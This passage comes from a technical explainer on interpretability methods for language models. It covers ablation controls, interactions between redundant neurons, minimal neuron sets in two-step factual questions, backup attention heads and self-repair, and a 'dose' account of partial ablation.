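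Wu and colleagues then expressed steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream vector's length, chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, and compared the target with a control concept. Steering still worked at every model size, but the upward trend was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. This interval is consistent with either no trend or a moderate rise, and it comes from only five models, so the audit leaves open whether there is a trend. The same caution applies when researchers double or shift neuron activations in different models, and reporting the size of the resulting change relative to the residual stream makes such results easier to compare.

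Held-out data can't correct a bias in the selection rule. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a straight line fit their activation against the size of a number, the activation of every top neuron rose or fell steadily with the number. When they ranked neurons by a curved fit instead, up to 43% of the top 30 in some models responded most to a number in the middle of the range. No amount of new data would have revealed these mid-range neurons under the straight-line ranking.

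### What to report for each control

| Control | Rival explanation | Minimum report |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks of equal size | Removing that many neurons does damage anywhere | Number of masks, median, all values and permutation p-value |
| Same number of neurons per layer | The mask lies in sensitive layers | Neurons per layer in both sets |
| Similar activation and output-weight norm | The selected neurons are simply large | Average contribution of both sets |
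| Similar displacement | The intervention pushes the selected neurons harder | Change in the residual stream for both sets |
| Correction for multiple tests | One of many masks or settings succeeded by luck | Everything tried, with corrected p-values |
| Interval over items | A few unusual items produce the effect | Number of items and sources, and answers changed in each direction |
| Held-out data | The neurons or settings fit the test items | Size of each split and what it separates |
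| Second selector | The selection rule creates the pattern | Results with both selectors |

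## Backup neurons and alternative sets

Passing every control in the previous section shows that a mask has a real causal effect on the task, but not that it is the only set of neurons with that effect. Other neurons may perform the same function in parallel, or take it over once the researcher ablates those in the mask.

### When either of two neurons is enough

Suppose two neurons, G and H, together add 2 to the news model's margin on weather items. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in the margin when the researcher ablates a set $S$ of neurons.

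| How the neurons work | Ablate G | Ablate H | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either one can supply the full 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| The model gets the 2 only if both work | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The effects are additive if ablating both neurons does as much damage as the two separate ablations combined. The interaction measures any departure from this:

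$$I(G,H) = \Delta(\{G,H\}) - \Delta(\{G\}) - \Delta(\{H\})$$

If either of two neurons is enough for the task, their effect shows up only when both are ablated together, as with A and B in the toy circuit of the first section. If the model needs both, each neuron appears to account for the full effect of 2 when ablated alone, so the separate effects add up to 4, twice the real total.

Larger sets of neurons have more interactions. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of patching a set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. A set of 12 neurons has 4,083 interaction terms, and measuring the neurons one at a time reveals none of them.

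In one reported case, patching more attention heads in GPT-2 small did less damage. The model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Patching the 26 heads of a well-known circuit for this task lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads supported the right name while the circuit was intact but favoured the wrong one once it was patched.

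Two neurons can appear to interact when measured by accuracy, even if their effects on the margin simply add. Suppose neurons G and H each add 1 to the margin of an item whose total margin is 1.5. Ablating either neuron leaves the answer right, but ablating both makes it wrong. The accuracy figures would look like those of two redundant neurons.

To find how many neurons an effect requires, the researcher sets a threshold for the effect's size. A minimal set is one whose effect reaches the threshold while no smaller set inside it does. If neurons G and H each add 1 to the effect, they form two minimal sets, {G} and {H}, at a threshold of 1, but only one, {G, H}, at a threshold of 2. The number of alternative sets therefore depends partly on the threshold. Several minimal sets also don't imply redundancy, since two neurons that the model needs together can each be a minimal set when the effect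 is measured by removing neurons.

### Twelve neurons and 4,096 subsets

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz asked how many neurons such an effect needs. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz looked for the same kind of effect in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

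Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, or chains, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first identify an intermediate entity, Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge. The models could recall nearly all the single facts but could combine them in only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains. When they failed, they typically answered with the bridge.

For each chain that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them at the last token of the prompt. The replacement values came from an easier question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba. An answer "flips" if the bridge then scores higher than the right answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

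| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips when all 12 neurons are patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated text begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Chains with flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
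| Median loss of margin, same chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median loss of margin, other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A loss of more than 100% means that the model ranks the bridge above the original answer. Changing the answer rarely required the full group, and in more than half of the flipped chains, two separate parts of the group could each change it alone. These counts are lower bounds for the whole model, because Yavuz searched only among the 12 selected neurons.

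Each group of neurons mainly affects its own chain, unlike the neurons in the capital-city study, which had much the same effect on every question. In the last row, Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different chain, using values from that chain's easier question, and the margin barely changed. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so the neurons don't encode only the bridge, and much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer.

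The evidence for separate subsets also rests on scores rather than generated text. On the Lion King chain in Qwen, Yavuz had the model generate its answer for four of the four-neuron subsets. The model answered "Simba" each time, but all these subsets contained the same two neurons, so they were not separate.

Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model had lower confidence in its answer. Of the 15 flipped chains with a normal margin below 4, 13 had such subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 chains with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this link exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results. The chains and models in the two groups also differ in other ways.

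The same pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by exactly 1. If the margin is 3.5, patching any four neurons flips the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and a group of 12 can't contain two separate sets of seven. The neurons are the same in both cases, and none is a backup for another.

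The measured effects were close to additive. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the study's threshold, and the effect of a subset was on average about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The alternatives in these groups therefore mostly reflect many small contributions that add up. Backups could still be common in the models, because Yavuz chose neurons by their individual effects, which excludes neurons that have an effect only when another is missing.

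Other research suggests that alternative sets are common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions. The search found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and more of them in larger networks. The paper also cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produced the answer in parallel. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with model size that some of them must produce nearly the same output by coincidence, and a small difference in output won't change the answer if it scores well above the alternatives. The proof concerns sets of connections, so it doesn't establish how many alternative sets of neurons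 a task has.

### Components that take over after an ablation

Redundant components can be active all the time, but some change their output when another component fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the best-known case while mapping the GPT-2 circuit described above. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of this copying.

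Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers compensated for one another in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the effect.

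Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the right token's score with the change in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after ablation.

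Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair. The first is that the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the scores. Ablating a head often makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything that remains larger than it would otherwise be. This accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair. The second is a small set of MLP neurons that partly cancel the head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. These neurons differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

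A backup that does nothing until another component fails is hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that its activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can all match those of an irrelevant unit. They therefore measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the primary set in place and with it removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect increases.

In GPT-2, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method detects backups for a particular set rather than a general response to damage. They also removed the name movers while holding the top eight candidates at their normal outputs, so that the candidates could not compensate. This lowered the margin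 by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied a lot.

The label "backup" can still mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the published backup heads and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 2 in layer 10 became six times as important without the name movers. Head 2 in layer 11 lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 once the name movers were gone.

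### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed that much apparent self-repair comes from a fixed relationship already present in the intact model. On their account, a unit that seems to compensate for an ablated neuron was already counteracting that neuron before the ablation, and the ablation only removes what the unit was responding to.

The researchers tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. They identified one or two core neurons in each model. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the twin removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

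Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the twin and $m$ the midpoint between them. Writing in a value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it has the same activation for the statement and its twin, and at −1 it has the twin's activation. The table gives the doses for two invented pairs of statements, both with a midpoint of 2.

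| Value written in | Activations 3 and 1 | Activations 2.2 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The normal activation | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The twin's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −10 |
| A dataset mean of 2.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

The same ablation can therefore change a neuron's activation very differently from one item to the next. In this example, zeroing the neuron pushes its activation well past its value on the opposite statement, while mean ablation leaves half of the signal in one pair and exaggerates it in the other. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses of magnitude up to 5.1.

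The researchers then looked at units in later layers. They define a unit's contribution $E$ as the drop in the margin when they replace its activation with its value on the twin, while holding the core neurons at a given dose. (In the twin's run, the core neurons receive the mirror image of that dose.) According to their model, $E$ follows a straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how the unit responds to those neurons. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, because it opposes the core neurons' signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, because it passes the signal on.

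Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B is a counterweight with an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model, the line gives −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so the neuron opposes the right verdict. The measured values were −0.77 for true statements and −0.75 for false ones. At a dose of 0, its opposition falls by half, to −0.39. At a dose of −1, the line gives +0.01, and the measured values were +0.02 and +0.05. The slope was the same throughout, but someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would think the neuron had begun to compensate.

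The line can also describe a unit that seems dormant. With an own value of 0.4 and a slope of −0.4, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.4 at a dose of 0 and 0.8 at −1. A true switch would stay at zero until the dose passed some point and then rise. Two measurements aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so the researchers used several doses.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units, most of them MLP neurons, and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope does not show that the response is linear, so they also fitted a line to each unit's responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve explained more, so the response is smooth and roughly linear, but probably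 not exactly linear.

The account also rests on only one true/false task, with the verdict read at a single token and doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1, the responses of most units flatten out. The researchers chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other neurons. They also accept that some components may really switch on only after an ablation.

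A test on GPT-2 gives the account some support outside that task. Seven of the ten later heads in the name-copying circuit responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. They include head 2 in layer 11, which had changed sides in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Two other heads barely responded, and the last had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled a head it depended on.

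In the three neurons checked, the shortening of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the change. This is consistent with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because swapping in a twin's activation doesn't necessarily shorten the stream the way deleting a component does. The result also doesn't establish that counterweights explain most self-repair on ordinary text, where nobody has yet measured doses.

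### Testing for alternatives in practice

For a small mask, a researcher can follow Yavuz and test every subset. A weather mask of 1,760 neurons has far too many subsets for that, but randomly dividing it into ten blocks of 176 leaves 1,024 combinations, which is few enough to test. If a few blocks produce nearly the whole effect, the mask is larger than it needs to be. The effect is spread widely if any five blocks produce nearly all of it, and in that case it matters little exactly which neurons the mask contains.

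Neurons outside the mask need a separate search. The simplest method is to exclude the mask's 1,760 neurons, run the selector again and build a second mask of the same size from the rest. The researcher then ablates each mask alone and both together. If ablating the first lowers the margin on weather items by 1.2, the second by 0.3 and both by 2.6, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. This interaction means the neurons in the second mask matter much more once those in the first are ablated.

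This comparison also needs a control, because a damaged model may be more sensitive to losing any further neurons. Ablating the neurons in the first mask together with a matched random set would show how much of the interaction is due to general fragility.

A selector based on firing probabilities may not find the backups, since they needn't be selective for weather. The method of Gong and colleagues looks for them directly, but it requires two ablation runs per candidate, which takes a lot of compute with 352,000 neurons. A version based on gradients did almost as well in their tests on attention heads. To apply it to neurons, the researcher would compute attribution scores with the model intact and again with the weather mask ablated, then test the neurons whose scores rose most. The usual problems with gradients still apply, so the final test should be a real joint ablation.

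Testing partial ablations takes only a few more runs. Although news items have no exact matches, the researcher can move each neuron a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way from its normal activation to its average on the other topics. If the margin falls steadily as the shift grows, that supports the estimate from the full ablation. If the margin holds until halfway and then collapses, the result depends heavily on the replacement value, and other components may be compensating for the smaller shifts.

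Yavuz recommends reporting the model's normal margin and the sizes of the subsets that produce the effect. The report should also include the candidate pool and the threshold, because a set is minimal only relative to both. For the Lion King chain in Qwen, the evidence supports the claim that patching 12 selected neurons at the last token changes the answer from Scar to Simba, and that four of them can be enough. Calling them "the Simba neurons" would imply that no other set could do the same, but the study didn't search for sets outside those 12.
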